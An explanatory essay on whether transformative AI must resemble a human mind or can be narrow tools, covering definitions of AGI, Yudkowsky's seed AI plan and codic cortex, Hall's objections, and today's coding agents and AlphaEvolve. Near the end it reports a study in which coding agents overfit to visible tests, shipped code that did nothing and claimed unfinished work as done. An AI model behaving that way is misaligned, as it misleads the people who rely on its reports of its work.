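# Whether transformative AI must resemble a human mind or can be narrow tools that search data and write software

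## What the question is and what its terms mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. People who forecast it, or warn against it, often imagine a humanlike agent that understands the world broadly, makes plans and pursues its own goals. Others imagine narrow tools that are closer to ordinary software. For example, a chemist might give a program a large body of data and get back a candidate drug, or a programmer might describe a function and get back working code. Enough of these programs, each good at its own job, might change the economy as much as an artificial person could. The question is whether transformative AI must resemble a human mind or could consist of such tools.

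Much of the disagreement depends on what "resemble" means. A machine can resemble a human mind in how it is built, in the range of things it can do, in pursuing goals, or in which goals it pursues. Someone who has argued for one of these similarities can easily assume the others without arguing for them.

### Transformative AI and general intelligence

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* applied the term to future AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, contrasts this definition, which concerns effects, with terms such as artificial general intelligence, which refer to what a system can do. The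 entry also reproduces part of Karnofsky's longer version, under which AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology. This version does not require the AI to be a single system or to have any interest in the result.

It is less clear how large a change would count. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions, lists Karnofsky's examples, including AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs and AI that makes major contributions to science or engineering. It then points out that nobody has spelled out what it would mean for such advances to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy found that most people who came across the definition misunderstood how large a change it required, and partly blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution",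 which sounds like the same thing.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and some require a likeness to people. *Position*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, compares nine definitions. One of them, from the 1997 article on military technology in which Mark Gubrud introduced the term, requires systems to rival the human brain "in complexity and speed", which is partly a requirement about how they are built. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which makes acting independently part of the definition. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition should cover what a system can do and not how it does it, so an AGI need not think or understand as people do, or be conscious.

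"Levels of AGI" grades AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is how many tasks it does at that level. A narrow system is competent in one domain or a few. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence, is narrow but gets the highest performance grade, "superhuman". ChatGPT and its competitors were classed as general but got "emerging", the lowest grade that counts as AI. Those grades date from September 2023 and are a poor guide to later models. Grading performance and generality separately makes clear whether a "more advanced" system does a task better or does more tasks.

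### Tools and agents

In this dispute, a tool computes an answer or a plan and leaves a person to act on it, while an agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Whether an agent is general is a separate question. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, defines an agent as a being with a mind and goals, and a *general* agent as one that can work on a broad range of goals.

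In practice there are degrees between the two. Morris and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy above the case where people do everything themselves. At the first, a person controls the whole task and uses AI for routine parts of it, such as checking grammar. At the second, the AI does a substantial piece of work when asked, such as generating code for a programmer. The third and fourth levels are collaborator and expert, and at the fifth, agent, the AI is fully autonomous. Better systems make the higher levels possible, but designers and users still choose the level, and they may give a very capable system little freedom. Morris and colleagues therefore measure capability and autonomy separately, although they expect the two to rise together.

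### Four ways to resemble a human mind

A system resembles a human mind in construction if its parts and how they work correspond to those of a brain. It resembles one in range of competence if it can do most of what people can do with their minds. It is an agent if it acts toward goals. Motives are the particular things people want and feel, such as status, safety, revenge or company. Four examples show that a system can have some of these properties without the others.

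| | Construction | Range | Goal-directed action | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No, one game | Only inside the game | No |
| Route planner | No | No, routes | No, it displays a result | No |
| Self-driving car | No | No, driving | Yes | No |
| Simulated human brain | Yes | Depends on whose brain | Depends on what it controls | Probably |

Stockfish, a chess engine, plays better than any human, and Morris and colleagues class it, like AlphaFold, as a superhuman narrow system. It searches enormous numbers of possible continuations and scores the resulting positions, which is not how a grandmaster thinks. It chooses every move to thwart its opponent without disliking the opponent.

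The route planner is Karnofsky's own example from 2012. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that Google Maps is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes, and that it has no "utility", meaning no overall score for the state of the world that it acts to increase. He allowed that an observer could fit such a score to its behaviour after the fact. A self-driving car may compute the same route, but it then drives it, making thousands of small decisions about steering and braking after the passenger has named a destination. That makes the car an agent, though a limited one. Morris and colleagues expect that even a car able to drive itself anywhere would count as narrow AI.

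The simulated brain is a thought experiment, since nobody has simulated a whole human brain. Suppose a program copied one person's neurons and connections and computed the signals passing between them. A copy of a newborn would be human in construction but able to do almost nothing. A copy of an experienced engineer would have the engineer's competence but couldn't act on anything without a link to the outside world. Either copy would probably have human motives, because a person's drives depend on the wiring that was copied. If a machine matched the engineer's competence by some other method, there would be no such reason to expect it to fear death or want a promotion.

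### Why one likeness does not bring the others

People are used to seeing these properties together because the only broadly competent minds they have dealt with are human. The philosopher Aaron Sloman named the wider view in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Yampolskiy (2014) opens his survey, *The Universe of Minds*, with that paper. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018), a talk published by Edge, includes the animal minds on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and all the AI that people might build. Shanahan also proposes splitting consciousness into aspects that "tend to occur together in humans" but could occur separately in a machine. He leans towards the view that human-level intelligence does not require consciousness, though he says the point needs more work.

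Sloman added in a later text that there is no single right architecture. Different designs succeed under different requirements, as the variety of living things shows, and comparing them usually means weighing several trade-offs. All of this shows that many designs are possible, but not which ones engineers will reach first. Every practical way to achieve broad competence could still conceivably involve a design close to the human mind.

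Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more specific argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). The paper begins with a thermostat that switches on the cooling at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, and so steers the room towards 73. The thermostat's behaviour is goal-directed, but it has no mind. A mind holds one picture of the world as it is and another of the world as desired, and picks the actions that it predicts will lead from the first to the second. Yudkowsky expected any AI working in the real world to do this. He therefore assumed the third likeness, which defenders of tools do not, and directed his argument at the fourth.

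Yudkowsky argues that instincts such as retaliation have many working parts and do not appear in source code by accident. His example is a punch on the nose. A person feels adrenaline and makes a fist before thinking. A young AI might only register that a fist had hit it and decide not to stand there next time. If it understood people better, it could look for ways to change the attacker's mind. Hitting back would be a strange idea for it to reach on its own, because retaliation appears to damage a second party and repair nothing. People hit back because retaliation discouraged further attacks on their ancestors, and natural selection made it an instinct.

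He reports often hearing the reply that a clever AI will notice that the instinct is useful and install it. He answers that an AI would be fast enough not to need it. Synapses work at about 200 cycles a second, so a brain has to prepare its reactions in advance. A processor running two billion steps a second can work out each time whether retaliation serves its goals. A built-in reflex would cut its response time by between 0.01% and 1%, but would sometimes make it strike back when doing so defeated the purpose, so a machine acting on its existing goals would not install one.

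Yudkowsky also argues that an AI need not be selfish, and he thinks this may be its deepest difference from a human mind. Human goals centre on the person who has them because natural selection acted on individuals. In his example, an AI needs 512 gigabytes of memory to run a city's traffic, and someone who hates the machine removes one gigabyte. The AI can detect that it has too little memory to model congestion well, but it has no special category for an attack on *itself*, as opposed to an attack on the memory or the traffic system. He also calls the robot rebellion of science fiction absurd, because resentment of low rank is a product of tribal politics among primates.

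None of this makes the machine safe. In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes the traffic controller running over pedestrians to raise average speeds because it has no concept of this being bad. The Singularity Institute later made the point under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", arguing that people need scarce resources that an AI could use for other purposes.

One objection is that developers might have to evolve an AI, which would then pick up evolved motives. Yudkowsky replies that human motives came from particular pressures. Evolving self-serving beliefs, for example, would require social competition, opportunities to lie, and something like a face that reveals what its owner believes. This is a good reply to the idea that human motives are inevitable, but it applies less to a machine that acquires human habits by a route other than evolution, as language models turned out to do.

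### How the question arose

Early writers disagreed about whether a machine's intelligence should be judged by its resemblance to a human. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that Alan Turing, for the purposes of his famous paper, had defined thinking as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter in a manner resembling a human being. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) instead defines an ultraintelligent machine by its performance, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

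Good drew his best-known conclusion, the "intelligence explosion", from that definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. In a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. His definition doesn't require the machine to be built like a human brain, but his plan for building one drew on the brain. He believed that its builders would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning.

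His definition covers *all* intellectual activities, but his argument for an explosion uses only one of them, the design of machines. A system that could design machines but do little else might be enough to cause one. Both sides later used this gap in their arguments. Yudkowsky's "seed AI", a program built to understand and improve its own code, starts from this idea. The dispute over tools began in 2011 with an exchange between Karnofsky and Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, which GiveWell (2011) published.

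### What a language model is

None of these writers had language models in mind, the kind of system that now dominates the field. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

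Developers set the parameters through training rather than by hand. The model predicts each token of existing text, much of it from books, web pages and published code, using the tokens before it. The error for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, and 0.5 gives about 0.69. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and this process continues over trillions of tokens. Developers call this stage pretraining, which Rosenbloom defines more generally as learning that finishes before real performance begins. He contrasts it with the lifelong learning of people and animals.

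The pretrained network continues any text plausibly, but this does not yet make it a useful assistant. Developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a human rater or an automatic check scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For code, the check can simply run the program against a set of tests. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many jobs in this way. It can work as an agent if they also connect its output to other software, so that a line of text can run a command or open a file and the result comes back as new input.

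Language models are not built much like brains. Morris and colleagues describe neural networks as loosely inspired by the brain, and take the success of the transformer, the design behind most language models, as a sign that AGI does not strictly need brainlike processes. The range of tasks these models can do is much closer to a person's than a chess engine's is. It is harder to say how humanlike their motives are. Yudkowsky's young AI was a blank slate, whereas a language model starts from an immense record of people boasting, pleading and taking revenge. He did consider a similar case in another footnote, where he wrote that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve the idea of punching back from its memories of human literature. With so little grasp of context, he wrote, it might just as well try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and complain of not being loved.

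## Seed AI: Yudkowsky's proposal for a program that improves its own code

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion required only a machine that could design machines. Between about 1998 and 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to turn that idea into an engineering plan. His "seed AI" would start less intelligent than a person but could rewrite its own program, and each improvement would help it find the next.

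Yudkowsky's proposal starts with a tool that helps programmers find bugs and ends with a mind more capable than any person's. He thought a program could become better than people at programming while still worse at most other things. If he was right, a fairly narrow system could start the transformation, even if the system that completed it was general.

He developed the idea over several texts. In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished draft to a mailing list, with the alternative title "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". A new version followed in 2000, then *General Intelligence and Seed AI* in 2001 and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* in 2002. These texts are about how to design the mind, and he wrote a separate document in 1999 and 2000 about how to get it built.

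### The fourteen steps

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a route from the software of the day to the "Singularity", his term for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He wanted to get there by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that someone would otherwise develop nanotechnology first and use it in a war that nobody would survive. He worked out the steps backwards from the finished seed AI.

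The plan had two lines of software, a new programming language called Flare and a framework for AI programs called Aicore. Other programmers could add modules to Aicore for particular subjects. Each module would let the AI represent its subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts bear on a goal, and invent designs that meet the goal. For instance, a programmer who wanted help with a company's cash flow would write a cash-flow module, and Aicore would supply general skills such as planning and looking for anomalies.

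| Step | Software | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flare Zero | A reduced version of the language, with 50% to 80% of the intended functionality | Make complex programs easier to write, especially those that follow rules made for people |
| 2. Aicore One | A basic AI framework, at first in the existing language Python | Reason about any subject that has a module; spot bugs |
| 3. Flare One | The full language, with Aicore in its editing software | Help programmers edit, debug and search code by meaning |
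| 4. Symmetric multiprocessing | Language features for computers with several processors | Make programs run faster on more processors |
| 5. Flare Two | Flare with Aicore inside the language itself | Let the AI use software libraries on its own, given a goal |
| 6. Aicore Two | A rewrite of Aicore in the best Flare available | Bring in the most widely used modules and a provisional goal system |
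| 7. Planetary AI Pool | A shared store of modules and rules of thumb | Let AIs on many computers exchange what they have learned |
| 8. Scalable software | Programs that do better work on better hardware | Give customers a reason to keep buying faster machines |
| 9. Self-optimising compiler | A translator between programming languages and machine code | Let the AI understand and speed up any program, including its own |
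| 10. Adaptive hardware utilisation | An extension of the compiler | Run ordinary programs on chips with a thousand processors |
| 11. Aicore Three | Aicore with modules that link themselves together | Let the AI improve its own design |
| 12. Ubiquitous AI | A merger of Flare and Aicore | Replace most programming with instructions in plain language |
| 13. Elisson | The seed AI | Redesign its own mind in order to think better |
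| 14. Transcendence | Elisson on powerful enough hardware | Pass human intelligence and take over the project |

Yudkowsky warned readers that the exciting part begins at step nine. By then, he expected Aicore to have modules that understood Flare programs and others that translated every other language into Flare, and even machine code, the instructions a processor runs. The AI could then read every part of its own program and rewrite itself to run faster, and the faster version could continue the work.

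He did not think this would be enough. Even Aicore Three, which could work on its own design and draw on discoveries from computers around the world, would probably end up "superbly optimized" and full of coding tricks but unable to do scientific research. Something creative had to come from outside, so in step thirteen researchers would explain every part of the AI to it, including the reasons for each design choice, and try to reproduce every useful detail of human thought. After that, he expected the AI to pass human level very quickly. He suggested that the Singularity Institute keep a nanotechnology lab in its basement, and guessed that the AI would need a couple of days there to develop full nanotechnology.

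Yudkowsky needed the early steps to build support for the later ones. He believed in what he called "mundane AI", and wanted to promote it as "a quiet, behind-the-scenes programming tool" that cut the cost of software. Aicore would be open-source, and the savings would give companies a reason to adopt and develop it. An industry would grow around it, and its engineers would learn the skills the seed AI needed. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave the same reason to a correspondent who asked whether he had started building the seed AI, saying he first had to make sure that there were computers able to run it and programmers able to write it.

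He later wrote at the top of the plan that much of it was obsolete. After he and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he came to think that a seed AI would take fewer resources than he had supposed, and that a private team might build one directly, in three stages, without an industry or an open-source project. He kept the old plan as a fallback. His new plan left out the long period of useful, narrow programming tools, the part of the old plan most like the future that defenders of tools have in mind.

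### Flare and why he dropped it

The programming language, Flare, lasted a year or two longer than the plan. Its programs and data would both be written in XML, a format that labels each item by name and lets anyone attach further notes to it, which would make it easy for one program to examine another. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) gives the example of a programmer who wants to find every place where some code adds three to a number, multiplies it by nine and stores the result in an account. A search for particular words will miss some of these places because there are many ways to write that operation, but a few lines of Flare could search for the operation itself.

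The same feature would help a young AI. Notes on a function could include a set of tests and a rule that the function must not change anything outside itself. The AI could alter the function, throw out any version that broke the rule, and time the others, without having to start by decoding machine code.

Yudkowsky (2001) launched the Flare project that July in *Fwd: flare announcement*, with Dmitriy Myshkin as its leader. The Singularity Institute hoped to write the first line of code in late August, but the project does not seem to have produced a finished language. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes a recruiting page for seed AI programmers that Yudkowsky wrote in 2003, when he already expected the work to be in Java, an ordinary commercial language.

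Yudkowsky's reason for dropping Flare comes second-hand, from Singularity Institute staff whom Karnofsky interviewed in 2011. Asked what impressive things the institute had achieved, they said that Flare might have become one, but that Yudkowsky had decided it was "the wrong problem to be solving". His colleagues' figures support this account. *Goals of Flare* estimated that cognitive science made up nine-tenths of self-improving AI, or perhaps 97%, and said that this part had very little to do with programming languages. Flare would have made code easier for an AI to take apart, but someone still had to work out how the AI would reason about it. Less than two weeks after the launch, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, told his mailing list that the milestones for seed AI had "nothing to do with Flare", although he still thought the language necessary.

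### Five levels of a mind

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002, published in print in 2007) describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised, interdependent parts. Yudkowsky compares them to bodily organs, since a person whose heart is removed dies rather than becoming slightly less efficient. He blames the failures of earlier AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle, such as logic or parallel processing, would explain everything.

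The design has five levels, each built on the one below:

- Code is the program itself, which does the job that nerve cells do in a brain.
- Sensory modalities turn raw data into features. Sight, for example, turns points of light into edges and surfaces. They also let a mind imagine things that are not in front of it.
- Concepts are patterns that the mind draws from what the modalities provide, such as "round" or "repeated".
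- Thoughts combine concepts into a structure for one occasion, much as a sentence combines words.
- Deliberation is a series of thoughts that explains something, makes a plan or produces a design.

Suppose the AI is trying to speed up a slow program. A modality shows that two loops do the same calculation. The AI recognises this as an example of the concept "repeated work". It then has the thought that saving the first result would make the second loop unnecessary. It uses deliberation to make the change, test the new version and decide whether to keep it.

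Yudkowsky thought that an AI would develop in the opposite order from people. Human ancestors had very complex brains before they had general intelligence. An AI project would more likely begin with crude versions of all the parts, working together as "a complete but imbecilic mind", and use whatever intelligence that mind had to help build the rest. His first milestones were to get the parts working separately, and then to have them produce a single thought together, with the programmers planning every step in advance.

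### A sense for code

The most unusual part of the design is a sense for perceiving code, which Yudkowsky called a "codic cortex" after the visual cortex, the brain region that processes sight. People see a chair without consciously working out where its edges are because the visual cortex does that for them, but they have nothing similar for code. Yudkowsky compared a programmer to a blind painter who has to put a picture together one pixel at a time and can't look at the whole to see that a line is crooked. He thought programs break so easily because programmers lack this sense.

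The modality would take in code of several kinds, from a simple teaching language to the language of the AI's own program and the machine code underneath. What it should then perceive is easier to explain with an example. This short function is in Python:

```
def large_average(prices, limit):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > limit:
            total = total + p
            count = count + 1
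    return total / count
```

A person reads the function as text, from top to bottom, and keeps track of the names. Given prices of 120, 80 and 200 and a limit of 100, `total` reaches 320, `count` reaches 2 and the answer is 160. The function evidently averages the prices above the limit. Many readers would stop there because its name matches that description.

`total` and `count` always change together, and only when a price passes the test. The last line divides by `count` without first checking that it is above zero. If no price exceeds the limit, as with prices of 40 and 60, `count` stays at zero and the program crashes. Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, uses a similar example, in which a program follows a pointer (the address of a piece of data) without checking that it leads anywhere. He wanted the AI to perceive a missing check as directly as an eye perceives an edge.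 One method he suggests is to learn what each line does by simulating it on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. An empty list of prices is an obvious special input, so this method would quickly reveal the crash.

Another programmer might write the function by copying the large prices into a new list and then dividing the sum of that list by its length. The two versions would share few words but have the same structure and the same crash. A working code modality would have to perceive them as nearly the same.

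Nobody has shown how to build this by hand. *Sensory modality for code*, a forum post that tries to fill in the details, starts from robot football, where software groups the pixels in a camera image into coloured shapes and the shapes into robots, then passes on only where the robots are and which way they face. The post proposes treating a program the same way, by putting a few lines in a box labelled with what they do, then putting several boxes in a larger box, and so on. The author does not work out how to produce the labels. Shortening a description of code is easy, but a useful label has to describe what the code does and leave out how it is written. The label for the example above would be "average of the large prices", and a system that could produce it would need a concept of an average.

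Yudkowsky was strict about what counted as a modality. He said that a codic cortex "doesn't write code. It sees code." Compilers and spreadsheets do some of the same work, but they don't qualify because they do not feed a larger system that forms concepts. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, did not qualify either, because it scored one board after another and, as far as Yudkowsky understood its design, could not notice a feature that recurred across them. He added that a modality on its own is "helpless". A code modality is therefore not a narrow system that could transform the world by itself, and its value depends on the four other levels.

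### In which senses the design is humanlike

Its design is humanlike only in outline. Yudkowsky did not want to copy nerve cells, and he called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". But he did borrow the human mind's division of labour, and he meant the analogy between the codic and visual cortex to be exact. He was also wary of leaving out human features that look useless. Studies of people with brain damage, for example, suggest that the brain's machinery for recognising faces, which seems irrelevant to an AI, also learns other fine visual distinctions. The design's least human features are the sense for code and the ability to inspect and change everything else.

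The AI starts out worse than people at nearly everything, may then become better at programming, and ends up better at everything. It pursues goals at every stage. Even Aicore One has a goal system, and Elisson's builders give it the explicit goal of improving its own thinking. These goals need not come with human motives, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave in his example of the punch on the nose. An AI could work on its own design without ambition or vanity, because its programmers set that task.

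A seed AI is thus an agent from the beginning, and it acts on itself. Karnofsky's route planner stops once it has displayed a route, but Elisson would carry out its own recommendations, each of which would change the system that made the next one.

### The claim about programming

Yudkowsky's central claim is that an AI with a code modality *may* not need human-level general intelligence before it can "beat a human in the specific domain competency of programming". J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who disagreed, quotes the passage in full in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*. Yudkowsky compares the AI with a human, not with all the world's programmers together. He also doesn't claim there that skill at programming would be enough for the AI to make itself generally intelligent, and *The Plan to Singularity* had suggested that it would not be.

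Hall replies that programming is "AI-complete", meaning it is as hard as general intelligence, so a machine that could do it could do everything else as well. He accepts that much of the work is bookkeeping, which computers do faster than people, but he thinks the difficult part is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program deals with. For example, someone who writes software to schedule hospital shifts has to know that nurses need time to sleep. Hall concludes that a special organ for code is unlikely to be much better at programming than the whole mind is at other things.

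Some history supports his view. Until the early 1980s, a branch of AI called automatic programming tried to build systems that would accept the same specifications as a human developer. One of Hall's mentors had worked on the last of these projects, Psi at Stanford, and thought they failed because nobody could get a computer to understand the specifications without first solving the general problem of AI. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) reports a similar diagnosis from his colleague Lou Steinberg, that if a specification is much simpler than the program it describes, understanding it can require knowledge about anything in the world.

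Yudkowsky could answer that a program working on itself already has its specification. A self-optimising compiler has to produce a new version of itself that does exactly what the old one did, but faster. It can check the result by running both versions, and it doesn't need to know anything about nurses. Hall's argument is weak for this kind of programming, and a narrow system could well outdo people at it.

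But a faster AI is not necessarily more intelligent. Hall expects ordinary hardware progress to make any human-level AI a thousand times faster within ten years, so that it could take a college course in ten minutes, but he denies that speed alone would let it learn things that people could never learn. To become more intelligent, the AI would need a specification of better thinking. Yudkowsky's specification for Elisson was the ability to represent, predict and manipulate reality better. Judging whether a new design met that standard would take a good deal of general intelligence. The reply therefore supports the claim about programming but does not show that an intelligence explosion would follow.

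Hall also argues that people already improve themselves as programmers, and at an exponential rate. He punched his first 10,000 lines of code into paper cards, and later wrote in a few lines what would have filled a box of cards in the 1970s. The gain came from better languages and algorithms, new ideas that people learned with the same brains as before. Hall had seen no argument that rewiring the brain would work better.

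An AI could both learn every idea that people have and change the machinery that uses those ideas. *RE: SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a subscriber's message to the mailing list where Yudkowsky had announced the 2000 version of his design, suggests some such changes. An AI could memorise exactly how all its development tools behave, and it could hold more than the five to seven things that a person can think about at once. Both abilities would help a programmer, but experiments would be needed to find out how much they add to the advantages of good ideas.

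Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could modify other rules of thumb, was the nearest thing to an experiment at the time. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and credited it with promising results in fields from games to circuit design. Hall cites the same program as evidence against him, because it worked well for a while and then stopped making progress, as did its predecessor and many other attempts at a machine that would keep improving itself. Some researchers had come to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Yudkowsky could fairly say that Eurisko lacked most of his five levels, including any sense for code. That defends his design from Eurisko's failure, but it also means that nobody had tested the design.

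Hall and Yudkowsky both made an assumption that later events contradicted. Hall wrote that people would have to understand how programming works before they could build an AI that could program. Yudkowsky denied that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" could produce a mind, and expected that it would take a huge amount of brilliant design by hand. Language models learned to program by predicting text, on a great deal of hardware. Nobody designed a code modality for them or had a theory of programming to give them. However, their training text covers far more than code, which fits Hall's view that a programmer needs to know about the world.

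By 2007 Hall and Yudkowsky were closer than the blog post suggests. In his paper, Hall thought it likely that a properly structured AI would program better than a human "of otherwise comparable cognitive abilities", which is most of Yudkowsky's claim. They still differed over whether this advantage could make up for a general intelligence well below a person's. Hall also believed that nobody would build such an AI soon. He predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That prediction has aged badly, since programming was one of the first skilled jobs in which AI became useful.

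Hall still thought unlimited self-improvement was possible, but only for a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. His reason was that science as a whole can go on learning without limit, even if most individuals cannot, because a community can drop a mistaken approach that one mind would stay stuck in. He thought the need for such a community would make any takeoff slower than Yudkowsky expected.

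Karnofsky objects that a program that can write a better AGI is probably an AGI already, because it would have to understand learning, planning and everything else the new system is supposed to do. If so, Yudkowsky's narrow stage would end before the important self-improvement began, and it would be misleading to call the process a programming tool turning itself into a mind.

One possible answer is that the program could build a better AGI through a series of small improvements rather than all at once. Each improvement might take only local knowledge, such as which of two memory systems retrieves the right fact more often. Engineers routinely improve machines this way, even when none of them fully understands the whole machine. The argument works as long as small improvements keep leading to larger ones, but Eurisko's improvements did not.

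Yudkowsky could also agree with Karnofsky's objection. In his 2002 paper, the AI starts as a general intelligence, although a very poor one, and LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines a seed AI as an AGI that rewrites its own code. If seed AI is general from the start, the objection doesn't weaken the proposal, but seed AI is no longer an example of a narrow system that changes the world. A better example would be the intelligent debugger from the early steps of the 1999 plan, which Yudkowsky valued as a step towards self-improving AI and as a way to draw the computing industry into developing it.

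## How today's AI systems write software, and how narrow they are

The intelligent debugger from Yudkowsky's 1999 plan now exists. Programs built on language models find bugs, repair them and write new code. Engineers use these models in two main ways, both of which need a result that a computer can check. A coding agent handles one job much as a programmer would, reading and editing files and running tests until they pass. An evolutionary search has a model write many versions of one program, scores them automatically and has the model vary the best ones.

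### Learning from code that runs

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to reward code that works. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Nemotron-3-Nano, a small Nvidia model, on 2,847 problems from programming contests. In each round, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 64 problems. Software compiled and ran every solution, then gave it a reward of 1 if it earned full marks and 0 otherwise.

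The algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 solutions succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The algorithm then makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely, roughly in proportion to those differences. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero, so the model learns only from problems it already solves some but not all of the time.

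The gain for this model was small, from 46.7% to 48.5% on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Earlier training to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model had raised its score far more, from 21.7% to 46.7%.

Reinforcement learning mattered more at OpenAI. Its *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the general model GPT-4o got a rating of 808 on the contest website Codeforces, which put it in the 11th percentile of competitors. o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, got 1673, in the 89th percentile. The contests took place after the models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised the answers.

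A later model, o3, learned to test its own work in a way nobody had programmed. When a fast solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slower but simpler program, ran both on small inputs and compared the answers.

### The loop around the model

A coding agent needs little besides the model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The user tells the agent where the project is, what is wrong and how to run the tests.

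Suppose the project contains the earlier function that averages the large prices, and someone reports that it sometimes crashes. The agent finds the function and runs it with prices of 40 and 60 and a limit of 100. Python stops and prints an error message that gives the line number and the cause, division by zero. The agent adds a check for a zero count, runs the tests and finishes when they pass. Running the program gives the agent some of the information that Yudkowsky wanted an AI to get through a sense for code.

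The agent making the repair still has to decide whether the function should return zero, return nothing or display a warning when there are no large prices. If no test covers this case, the agent may choose something the customer did not want. This is a small example of the problem with short specifications that Hall's colleague Steinberg described.

Larger jobs leave more room for such mistakes. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build 25 other agents, let them test their work on a limited set of cases, and graded the products on cases they had not seen. The builders fitted their work to the visible cases and failed on requirements that those cases left out. Systems that learned to program by passing tests seem to keep working toward the tests they can see. Some builders delivered code that looked complete but did nothing when it ran. Builders also claimed to have finished work that their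 own records showed they had not. Giving them more cases, a prescribed design or an instruction to test changed the scores, but results on the unseen cases stayed low.

### Evolving a program: AlphaEvolve

Evolutionary search suits problems where a program's quality can be measured as a number. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that works this way. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring program. The system then prompts Google's Gemini models to improve on some of the best programs so far, using a fast model for many ideas and a slower, stronger one for better ideas. The scoring program runs each new version, and the system stores the results in a database for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this to natural selection, with the language model providing the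 mutations. The model's changes usually make sense as code, whereas random mutations mostly break a program.

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications of single numbers and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49.

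The small saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds for large matrices, because a large matrix can be treated as a 4×4 grid of smaller matrices, each of which is a 4×4 grid in turn. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has six levels, because 4⁶ = 4,096. The number of multiplications therefore falls by about 12%, from 49⁶ to 48⁶, although real computers also spend time on additions and moving data.

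Google had already built a specialised system, AlphaTensor, that worked only on matrix multiplication. For 4×4 matrices, it found improvements only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve, which uses general language models, went further and also made progress in other fields. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

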